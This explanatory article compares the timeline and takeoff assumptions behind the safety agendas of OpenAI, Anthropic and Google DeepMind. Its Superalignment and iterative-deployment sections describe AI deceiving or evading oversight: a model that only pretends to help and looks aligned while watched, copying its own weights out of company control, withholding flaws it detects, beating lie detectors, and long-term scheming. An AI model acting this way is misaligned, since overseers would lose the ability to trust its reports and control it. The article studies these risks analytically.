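# Timeline and progress-continuity assumptions in the safety agendas of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

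## What a safety plan has to assume about the future

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to build AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. All three have also published safety agendas, which describe the research and safeguards they intend to use to make such AI safe. Much of this work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Because the agendas concern systems more capable than any that existed when the companies wrote them, each depends on assumptions about the future, especially about when very capable AI will arrive and how abruptly.

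Safety plans depend on when human-level AI might arrive, because research takes time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's agenda, explicitly favors methods that would be ready sooner. Its main plan uses rough, empirical methods rather than ones that might one day give strong theoretical guarantees, but perhaps too late to be useful. It leaves formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software behaves) and the basic science of deep learning as worthwhile longer-term bets. That order makes sense if human-level AI could come within five years, but someone confident that it was thirty years off would have good reason to reverse it.

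Safety plans also depend on how gradual progress is. With most technologies, engineers can release a product in stages and fix problems as they appear. Shah and colleagues accept this approach for ordinary harms but not for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because waiting to observe one would be too dangerous. Safety researchers therefore have to gather evidence on weaker systems and hope that it holds for stronger ones, which is more likely when the next system resembles the last.

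OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how much a company's conduct can depend on whether it expects progress to be sudden or gradual. OpenAI used to think of human-level AI as a single moment at which toy systems would become world-changing ones. On that view, developers can learn little from existing systems and can only use them to rehearse for that moment, by treating them with more caution than their power warrants. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which developers learn how to make each one safe by studying how people use the one before it, so it counts releasing a product as safety work instead of as a risk.

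A safety method can stop working even if progress is gradual. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that this method relies on people being able to judge what the model does, and that they will lose this ability once the model is much smarter than they are. Models can reach that point in small steps, though small steps do give warning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described a current example of such a warning in *An Alien Mind*. One of the company's main checks is to read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI's evaluations indicate that this check is becoming progressively less reliable. The company has had time to notice and to look for fixes, though Pachocki did not claim to have found them.

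### What is supposed to arrive

A timeline is only as clear as the milestone it refers to, and the companies use different milestones. The most common term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines it in plain language as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes systems "generally smarter than humans", which sounds like a higher bar and is certainly vaguer. For planning, Google DeepMind uses a stricter level that it calls Exceptional AGI, a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

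In recommendations it sent to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic listed four properties of what it calls powerful AI. Such a system matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every interface open to a person working at a computer, can reason through a complex task on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. A system could easily meet Google DeepMind's standard and miss Anthropic's, since a chemist in the top 1% of skilled chemists is still some way short of a Nobel Prize. Superintelligence is a higher standard still, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans, or groups of humans, in nearly every field.

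A timeline is a belief about when AI with a specified capability will exist. It is best given as a range of dates with probabilities, because with only a year, readers can't tell whether the forecaster thinks such AI is nearly certain by then or just possible.

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow according to how much calendar time it takes. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses another definition that is easier to measure. It defines takeoff as the time from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can automate all of them. Davidson's median estimate was about three years. His period ends at about the point where Altman's begins, since Altman meant the passage from the first AGI to its more powerful successors. A "three-year takeoff"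 can therefore refer to two periods that hardly overlap.

Finally, inputs are the computing power (usually shortened to compute), data and research effort that go into AI progress. The research effort may come from people or from AI systems.

### Deadlines, forecasts and planning premises

Some of the dates the companies have published are predictions, but others are part of statements that would not be proved wrong if the date passed. Much of the argument over the companies' timelines treats them all as predictions.

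*Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a new team and the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. This is a self-imposed deadline. Missing it would mean that the problem was harder or the effort smaller than OpenAI had hoped, but it would not be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

Anthropic's recommendations to the White House forecast that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If no system with the four properties exists by the middle of 2027, the forecast was wrong. Anthropic gave no probability there, so nobody could say how badly wrong it was.

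Google DeepMind uses 2030 as a planning assumption, and its safety plan has to work whether or not powerful AI systems exist by then. Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. Because the time may be short, they want an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers can put in place quickly whenever they need them. A one-in-ten chance would be enough to justify this, and if 2030 passes without powerful AI, that would not show that the company was wrong to prepare. A fair critic would have to argue that the chance was always negligible, or that preparing for early arrival took resources from work needed for later arrival.

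The three kinds of statement are easy to confuse, and sometimes appear on one page. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI set a four-year deadline and also wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". It added in a footnote that it was very uncertain about the speed of development and had chosen to aim at the harder target. A reader who concludes that OpenAI predicted superintelligence for 2027 has mistaken the deadline for a forecast. A forecast can also become a premise. Anthropic opened a list of policy proposals with its forecast, and the proposals included tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. A government that adopted the list on that schedule would be planning around the forecast without a probability to help it judge how far to rely on the date.

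### Smooth in inputs, abrupt in time

Claims about the shape of progress are similarly ambiguous. Progress can be smooth relative to its inputs without being smooth over calendar time.

Suppose an AI system's capability rises by one unit every time cumulative research input doubles. People do the research for three years, and the input doubles once a year. At the start of the fourth year, AI systems take over, and the input doubles every month.

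| End of year | Doublings during the year | Cumulative research input | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 32,768 | 15 |

In this example, capability rises in a straight line when plotted against doublings of input, because each doubling adds the same amount. Plotted against time, it rises by one unit in each of the first three years and by twelve in the fourth. If a safety team needs six months to test a new model, then in the early years the best model is half a unit ahead of the tested one by the time the team reports. In the fourth year it is six units ahead, twice the progress of the first three years combined.

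Google DeepMind relies only on the first kind of smoothness. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps when compute, data and research effort grow gradually. They put no limit on speed in calendar time, because they think it plausible that automated research will accelerate itself. They propose having AI do a growing share of the safety work too, so that safety labour grows along with the labour spent on building. In the example, if automation also makes the safety team twelve times faster, its test takes two weeks and the gap shrinks back to half a unit. If part of the test can't be sped up, such as watching how real users behave over several months, the gap stays open.

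A true discontinuity would look different on both charts. One doubling of input would bring twelve units at once, and extra testers, human or automated, would not help because there would be no intermediate models to test.

Research input has already begun to rise in ways that a count of researchers would miss. OpenAI reported, according to Fortune (2026), that experiments per researcher reached their highest level in mid-August 2026 since it began tracking them in January 2025. AI agents now do much of the troubleshooting that colleagues once did for one another. The figure is the company's own, and the situation does not yet match the fourth year of the example, because over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once.

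*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) objects to OpenAI's use of the word "continuous" to describe AI progress. It is a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit critical of the race to superintelligence, in a series of its staff's own views. The essayist pointed out that forecasters call progress continuous when it stays on the trend that past data would have led them to draw, so continuous progress can be predictable and still bring upheaval. OpenAI seemed to want the word to mean slow and manageable, while also expecting a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. The essayist took this to mean centuries of change within a few years, though OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would *start* within a few years. The objection still holds, because OpenAI's case for learning from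 each released system depends on having enough calendar time between systems to do the learning, and continuous progress does not guarantee that time.

### Short or long, slow or fast

When AGI arrives and how quickly things move afterwards are separate questions, and Altman's post of February 2023 set them against each other in a two-by-two matrix. For a safety team the four cases look roughly like this:

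| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | Little time to prepare, then years of work with human-level systems | Little time before AGI and little after it |
| **Long timelines** | Ample time both before and after | Decades to develop theory, then months to find out whether it works |

Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. Long timelines with a slow takeoff would offer the same advantages and more time before takeoff, but Altman thought that waiting would make a slow takeoff less likely, partly because of what he called compute overhang. Chips keep getting cheaper and more numerous, so if the decisive advance in AI comes late, developers will be able to run it at once on an enormous stock of hardware,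 and capability will rise quickly. If it comes early, having to build more hardware as they go will slow them down. He also thought that shorter timelines made coordination easier, presumably because few companies were then at the frontier.

The overhang argument is weaker than it looks. Companies buy chips in such quantities because AI is advancing, so slower research would probably have meant fewer chips. A very early AGI would also arrive while developers still had plenty of room to raise their spending, which is another overhang. A company that hurries gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which makes coordination harder. The argument would also justify speed for a company whose business depends on it, though that doesn't prove it wrong.

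Altman did not quite expect the safest quadrant either. In the same post he wrote that even a takeoff that began slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages, and that AGI developers would likely need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* later listed slowing the whole field, as systems capable of improving themselves come near, among the decisions that safety research could inform. By September 2026 Pachocki had a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development. He thought that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

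## OpenAI's four-year deadline and its automated researcher

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment", which put the deadline in July 2027. It formed a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company believed superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and admitted it had no way to steer or control it. It promised the work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", for use over the four years.

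Leike explained the plan in two podcast interviews that summer, one with Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, and one with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He told Wiblin that "secured to date" covered the hardware OpenAI could already use plus everything it had on order, which was a large but fixed amount. If a company holds 100 units of compute in 2023 and doubles its stock every year, it will hold 800 by 2026, and the promised 20 units will be 2.5% of that, even before the company spreads them over four years. Leike thought it was better to compare the promise with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and by that measure it was much more than a threefold increase.

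### Automating alignment research

OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at very large scale. Leike told Filan that he expected to hand over work task by task rather than job by job, and that the system would bring large gains only once it did 99% or 99.9% of the work. If AI does a share *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work can therefore at most double output, while automating 99% can multiply it by up to 100 and automating 99.9% by up to 1,000. The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted that it would pass 100 within the four years, so nearly all the growth in its output had to come from AI.

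An AI system that does alignment research could cause harm by recommending methods that look sound to its human colleagues but leave later systems free to pursue other ends. Leike told Wiblin that he expected AI to become good at machine-learning research without his team working on it, and that the team's job was to make such a system trustworthy enough for people to rely on its alignment work. OpenAI divided this job into developing a training method, validating the result, and stress-testing the whole process.

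For training, the main idea was scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI. Leike said that in a 2022 experiment, people who saw critiques written by a model found 50% more flaws in summaries. Alignment research has no set of known correct answers to test against, so he proposed other ways to measure progress. Researchers can plant a flaw in good work and count how often AI-assisted reviewers catch it. They can also train one copy of a model to tell flawed work from sound work and ask another copy to describe the flaws. If the first copy detects problems that the second leaves out, the model can detect problems that it doesn't report. Since people can't check everything, the team also wanted to study generalisation, meaning how well a model applies what it learned on questions people can mark to questions too hard for them to mark.

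Validation needs tests that developers never train on, because a model trained against a lie detector may only learn to beat it. Leike's leading candidate for such a test was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, though Leike conceded that the explanations were on average not very good. For the stress test, researchers would deliberately train a deceptive model with a harmless aim, such as running a command that does nothing, and see whether their checks caught it.

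### Why four years

One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether Leike expected AGI in four years. Leike answered that nobody knew how long there was, but that many at OpenAI thought things could move quickly, and he wanted a solution well before anyone needed one. Four years was a compromise between having a solution early and setting a deadline the team might meet. He told Filan that the goal was ambitious but felt achievable, and that a solution by then would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be very fast.

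Leike worked backward from the deadline. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. He wanted the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, assuming AI was capable enough by then, which left a year to use it on superintelligence.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the announcement that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved. This would have been hard, since Leike told Filan that experts disagreed about even the most promising directions, but it meant that OpenAI's own judgment that it had succeeded would not be enough.

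OpenAI could miss its 2027 deadline for an automated researcher because models were still too weak to help with alignment research. It had tried GPT-4 for this and found it not very useful. If models stayed that weak, superintelligence would also be further off and the problem less urgent. The bad case was that models became very capable and alignment methods fell behind. Leike told Filan that the team would then have to tell the public. He also told Wiblin that it would be time to bring the leading companies together, put more resources into alignment and perhaps slow the work on capabilities. He could argue for these steps but not decide on them, since OpenAI's board had the last word on releases.

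### Useful before dangerous

The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to do alignment research but not yet able to defeat the people checking it. Leike thought such a period likely because doing the research and defeating the checkers take different skills. He worried about a model that could lie consistently or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration, but not about one that merely knew a great many facts. Developers can test for these dangerous abilities and for how much the model helps with research, then compare the results.

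Filan doubted that the skills needed for alignment research could be separated so neatly from dangerous ones. A useful alignment researcher has to be creative, make plans and understand misalignment very well, and a system with all of those abilities may already be dangerous. He wondered what problems would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could align it.

Leike replied that the order in which abilities appear is an empirical question. He also thought the system could do without long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. And since the automated researcher would not have to compete with commercial products, OpenAI could use a less capable version that was easier to trust. Filan pointed out that even suggesting the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike proposed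 describing the project in the prompt and having people rate each suggestion, so that training never rewards the model for an outcome years away. This removes one source of long-term scheming, but it depends on people judging each suggestion well, and the plan aims to leave people with 1% of the work or less.

Leike was confident in those judgments because he believed that checking work is easier than doing it. Choosing a good smartphone is far easier than making one, and he thought the same was true of alignment research. But he also told Wiblin that people are terrible at finding bugs in code and that fraudulent research has sometimes survived for decades. So checking work can still be too hard even if it is easier than doing it, especially when its author is good at hiding flaws.

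The plan did not depend on a slow takeoff. Leike told Filan that a fast one was "reasonably likely" and that automated researchers might be the only way to keep up with it. He gave two reasons to think they could. Large training runs take months, so developers can use each system for a while before its successor is ready. He also expected alignment to gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because fewer people worked on it. That is true if both fields get similar amounts of AI labour. If each gets AI labour in proportion to its existing budget, alignment stays as far behind as it was, which is why the 20% promise mattered so much to the plan.

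Leike wanted the first automated researcher to align the next model, which would help align the one after that, and so on. He did not expect it to align superintelligence directly. This approach requires each model to be similar enough to the last for the earlier model's help to be useful. Reed, introducing an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, reported that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought the companies' alignment plans might work but saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working from human-level AI to superintelligence, the transition that Leike's approach has to cover.

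### The end of the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and more than three years before the deadline. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike said publicly as he left that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, and Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence.

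Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated it the promised compute. OpenAI has some defence, because the promise ran until 2027 and Leike had told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. He had also told Filan that they still had a lot of work to do on how to use it wisely. But Leike's complaint on leaving agrees with the account Fortune's sources gave. OpenAI had also called the team its chief basic research bet on the problem, so if the team could not get the compute it wanted, OpenAI was not carrying out the promise as announced.

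The remaining researchers moved to other parts of the company. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, says that it has dedicated alignment and safety teams but that many teams share the research. Leike told Filan that work on aligning current models had already spread in the same way, from the alignment team to projects involving more than a hundred people after ChatGPT's success. Spreading the work puts safety researchers close to the models they study. But in 2023 outsiders knew who was responsible for the long-term problem, by what date and with what budget, and all three are harder to see when the work is shared.

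### Learning from each release

OpenAI's next general statement, *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), set no date for solving alignment. It relied instead on the view that progress is continuous, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI called this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and studying how people use them. It had already argued for this approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that most expert predictions about the technology had been wrong and that this made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". Leike's plan to use each model to help align the next had also assumed that the steps between models would be small.

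As evidence, OpenAI said that models had become steadily more useful over the years. It did not claim that this had to continue, and it wrote that it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold. It also warned against assuming that models will be aligned by default, and described lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It said it was "not yet proven" that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, a hope the 2023 plan had relied on.

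The company also expected that some models would be too risky for an ordinary release. It might test these in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools an AI had developed while keeping the AI itself private. These precautions are sensible, but each reduces what the company can learn from wide public use, so it will learn least from iterative deployment about the most dangerous systems.

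Public use also provides little evidence about the failure that most worried Leike, a model that only pretends to want to help. He told Wiblin that while people are watching, such a model looks exactly like one that truly wants to help. Millions of satisfactory conversations will not distinguish the two, so the Superalignment plan had relied on interpretability and deliberate stress tests. Iterative deployment is much better at finding visible harms, such as new kinds of misuse or instructions that trick a model into breaking its rules.

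OpenAI drew criticism for citing its caution over GPT-2 as an example of the older, discontinuous view. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release while at OpenAI, replied that the caution was justified at the time and fully consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI also seems to have reconsidered its wording. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier version in which the discontinuous view leads to caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power. In the later version, the caution is "outsized" and safety lessons come from it, which sounds less like an admission of overreaction.

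MIRI's essayist drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. The disagreement is partly about whether people could recover from the first serious failure. OpenAI's method works well if they could, but the document gives little argument that they could.

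By September 2026, Pachocki was describing future progress as less gradual. If AI stayed on its current path, he expected the systems of the next few years to bring further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" compared with those since 2023. He also wrote that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise OpenAI. This does not directly contradict the 2025 document, because a series of systems can include large steps, but larger steps make it harder to learn about the next system from the current one.

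### An intern, then a researcher

OpenAI set dates again in October 2025, when Altman and Pachocki said in a livestream that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the intern as a system that would significantly speed up human research and the researcher as one that could run independent projects. According to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025), the researcher would handle projects from start to finish.

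Reporters disagreed about what kind of statement this was. The Information called it a "very specific prediction", but Altman's own words were more careful. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as calling the 2026 date "plausible", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that he conceded OpenAI might fail completely. Like the 2023 deadline, both dates were targets that OpenAI set for itself.

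In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements and kept the March 2028 date for the researcher. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It described the researcher only as a system that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. That sounds less independent than what the press reported in 2025, although a system could run a whole project alone while people supervised the programme. With no fixed test, OpenAI will have some freedom to decide in 2028 whether it has succeeded.

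The two sets of dates do not fit together well:

| Date | Leike's 2023 schedule | OpenAI's 2025 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Techniques for aligning an automated researcher | |
| Mid-2026 | Automated alignment researcher mostly finished | |
| September 2026 | | Automated research intern |
| July 2027 | Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | |
| March 2028 | | Automated AI researcher |

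Under its newer goals, OpenAI expects to have an automated researcher eight months after the date by which it had planned to solve the alignment problem with one. Leike had allowed for such a delay, telling Filan that if the capabilities came late, the project would take longer "for the best reasons".

The kind of automated researcher OpenAI plans to build has also changed. Leike told Wiblin that a system very good at machine-learning research would not particularly help alignment over capabilities, and that his team did not want to hasten its arrival. OpenAI now aims to build such a system, and argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an automated alignment researcher. Pachocki said the company's first priority was to iterate with it on the alignment problem, but he also wanted to build it because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier of AI research.

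Whether an automated AI researcher can do alignment research depends on which tasks it can handle. Leike expected the whole field to automate implementing and running experiments, but he thought his team would have to automate deciding what to investigate in alignment. In OpenAI's figures for 2026, high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write. This alone is weak evidence that the agents do little planning, because plans take fewer words than code, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

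### Whether the deadline had a basis

An obvious objection to the 2023 deadline is that nobody can schedule a discovery. Nobody had aligned a superintelligence, so OpenAI had no earlier project on which to base an estimate. Leike told Filan that he did not know what a solution would look like and did not think anyone did, though he guessed that it might include formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. Generalisation was one of the team's main lines of research in 2023, and three years later Pachocki wrote that OpenAI still had no satisfactory theory of it and was unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

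Leike's reasons answer part of this. He chose four years mainly by asking when a solution might be needed, which is a sensible way to decide how urgently to work even when nobody knows how long the work will take. He had also narrowed the problem by aiming only at a system about as smart as the people studying it. And reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked far better than he expected. On real tasks from OpenAI's paid service, human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model a hundred times larger without this training. This was encouraging, but mostly as evidence about the easier part of the problem, because he agreed that the method would not work on superintelligence.

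Leike told Filan that he put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. A prediction market that used play money gave 15% to success within the four years. Both estimates could be right, since Leike's had no deadline. But if the market was even roughly right, the problem would probably still be unsolved in 2027, and OpenAI needed a plan for that. Leike could offer honesty and an appeal to the other companies, but the announcement did not oblige OpenAI to slow down.

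In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from July 2023, Shapira argued that the company should stop instead of racing to find a solution in time. The deadline was a reasonable way to get researchers working early on systems that did not yet exist. But it gave the people building those systems no reason to wait for a solution, which is a flaw even if one doesn't favor a pause. In a 2026 post, OpenAI said that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, though OpenAI itself decides which systems those are. In the same post, it confirmed the March 2028 date for the automated researcher, admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and gave no date for finding out.

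## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI around 2026 to 2027

Anthropic's dates are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, whereas OpenAI's were mostly goals for its own research. Most of Anthropic's forecasts come from Dario Amodei, its cofounder and chief executive. Both he and the company have pointed to 2026 or 2027, but they have worded the forecast differently nearly every time, and some versions are much easier to prove wrong than others.

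### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, wrote that he disliked the term AGI and used "powerful AI" instead. He gave it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write a difficult codebase from scratch.
- It can use every interface open to a person working remotely, with more skill than the most capable humans.
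- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or cooperate as people do.

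Amodei called powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in January 2026 and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

In its 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic kept only the first four properties, and for the first it required only that the system match a Nobel winner. It mentioned the country of geniuses as a useful way to picture powerful AI but left the number and speed of the copies out of its list. A brilliant system that was slow, and so expensive that its owner could run only a hundred copies, would meet the company's definition but not Amodei's. The difference matters for safety because people could plausibly check the work of a hundred such systems, but not of millions working at ten times human speed. Any plan to have AI do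 most of the safety research also needs many copies.

Amodei did not expect powerful AI to change the world overnight, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and laws and habits take time to change. He also rejected the view that greater intelligence would add little, and guessed that enough talented researchers could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. In 2026 he added that many of the effects on society might come a few years after the technology. A safety team would still need its safeguards ready when the system first ran, even if the effects on medicine or jobs came later.

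### How the wording changed

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He set the question of timing aside because the essay was about what would happen after powerful AI arrives. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, took this as an admission that he had no clear timeline.

In its 6 March submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also wrote, without hedging, that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The two statements are consistent, since the first gives the earliest likely date and the second gives the latest.

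In the web post that announced the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post presented the submission's earliest date as the expected one and dropped most of 2027 from the range. Anthropic attributed the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had only called 2026 possible. If powerful AI appears in the summer of 2028, the submission will still be correct, but the post's forecast will be off by more than a year. Somebody probably dropped the hedge when condensing the submission, but the post is still the company's published forecast.

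In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei hedged his forecast again, writing that such AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also "considerably further out". His essay starts from the premise that there was "a decent chance" of it arriving in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. These phrases are closer to probabilities than anything in the earlier documents, but he gave no numbers, so one reader could take "a decent chance" to mean 20% and another 50%. He presented the estimate as a repetition of what he had written in 2024, but the 2024 essay had allowed for powerful AI in 2026, and one to two years from January 2026 means 2027 at the earliest.

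The company then chose a later year. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper on competition with China, it described 2028 as "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived", and it equated transformative AI with the country of geniuses. A month later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that if the trends behind AI progress continued for "only a year or two longer", powerful AI was likely. In calendar dates, the six statements compare as follows:

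| Statement | Earliest arrival | Expected or likely arrival | Latest arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 2026 | | |
| Submission, March 2025 | Late 2026 or 2027 | | January 2029 |
| Web post, March 2025 | | Late 2026 or early 2027 | |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 2027 | Within "the next few" years | |
| Policy paper, May 2026 | | By 2028 | |
| Amodei, June 2026 | | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if the trends hold | |

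Between the web post and the June 2026 essay, the expected date moved later by up to about a year, but Amodei's confidence seems to have risen. In January he gave a decent chance that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years. In June he called arrival over about the same span likely, but only if the trends held. That condition makes the June forecast harder to judge, because if mid-2028 passes without powerful AI, the forecast will have failed only if the trends plainly continued.

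### Why so soon

Amodei's main argument comes from scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's account of its research strategy, traces this belief to the mid-2010s, when some of its future staff noticed that the compute used to train the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 several of them worked out the laws, which helped to justify training GPT-3, an early large language model with more than 173 billion parameters. At that time they thought that logical reasoning, long-term memory or handling different kinds of data, such as images, might block further progress. By 2023 they believed that several of these obstacles had been overcome. Training a leading model also still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so developers could spend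 much more.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic three years earlier, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were now handing over almost all their coding to it. If the exponential trend continued, he wrote, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than people at essentially everything. He acknowledged that the trend might not continue, but it had lasted for about a decade and he was extending it by only a few years.

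The weak step in the forecast is getting from a trend in capabilities to a date for powerful AI. If a model's score on some general test rises by ten points a year, that gives a date only if somebody knows what score a system needs to run a research project alone for weeks. Amodei offered no such calculation and wrote that the timing deserved an essay of its own. He also claimed steady gains only on the cognitive skills that "we are able to measure", and the ability to choose a good research question is hard to measure. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that larger models differ from smaller ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. Overall progress can therefore be smooth even if it is hard to predict when a particular ability will appear.

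Scaling laws also relate capability to compute, so predicting the year powerful AI will arrive requires a forecast of how quickly compute will grow. Anthropic included one in its submission, projecting that by 2027 training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. If developers could not get the chips or the power, powerful AI would arrive later than forecast even if the scaling laws held.

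Amodei's other argument is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, so simply extending the trend "probably underestimates the likely rate of progress". He thought the current generation of AI might be able to build the next one autonomously within one to two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. But Amodei noted in his essay that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, managing computing systems and deciding how to improve a product. As with Leike's plan at OpenAI, the work left to people limits the gain, so development may speed up much less than one would expect from the 90% share.

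Anthropic had already written in 2023 that feedback loops from using AI in AI research could make the transition to very capable systems "especially swift", and it gave coding models as an early example. Its case for a short timeline has always included some expectation of a fast takeoff.

### Planning for different levels of difficulty

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023, 19 months before Amodei's first essay. The company expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, starting "perhaps in the coming decade". It thought this more likely than not and conceded that its work on AI might have biased its judgment. It would have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but felt it had to prepare for the one it expected.

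Anthropic was more concerned with its uncertainty about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe than with timing, and it described three kinds of scenario. Its plan did not depend on a particular year.

In optimistic scenarios, existing methods would be largely enough to align advanced AI. These included reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using AI feedback based on written principles. Catastrophe would be unlikely whatever Anthropic did, so its alignment work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and the company might turn to problems such as job losses and shifts in power between countries.

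In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe would be a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work could prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to matter most in these scenarios. It could make progress in the easier ones by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, while its best hope in the harder ones was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand.

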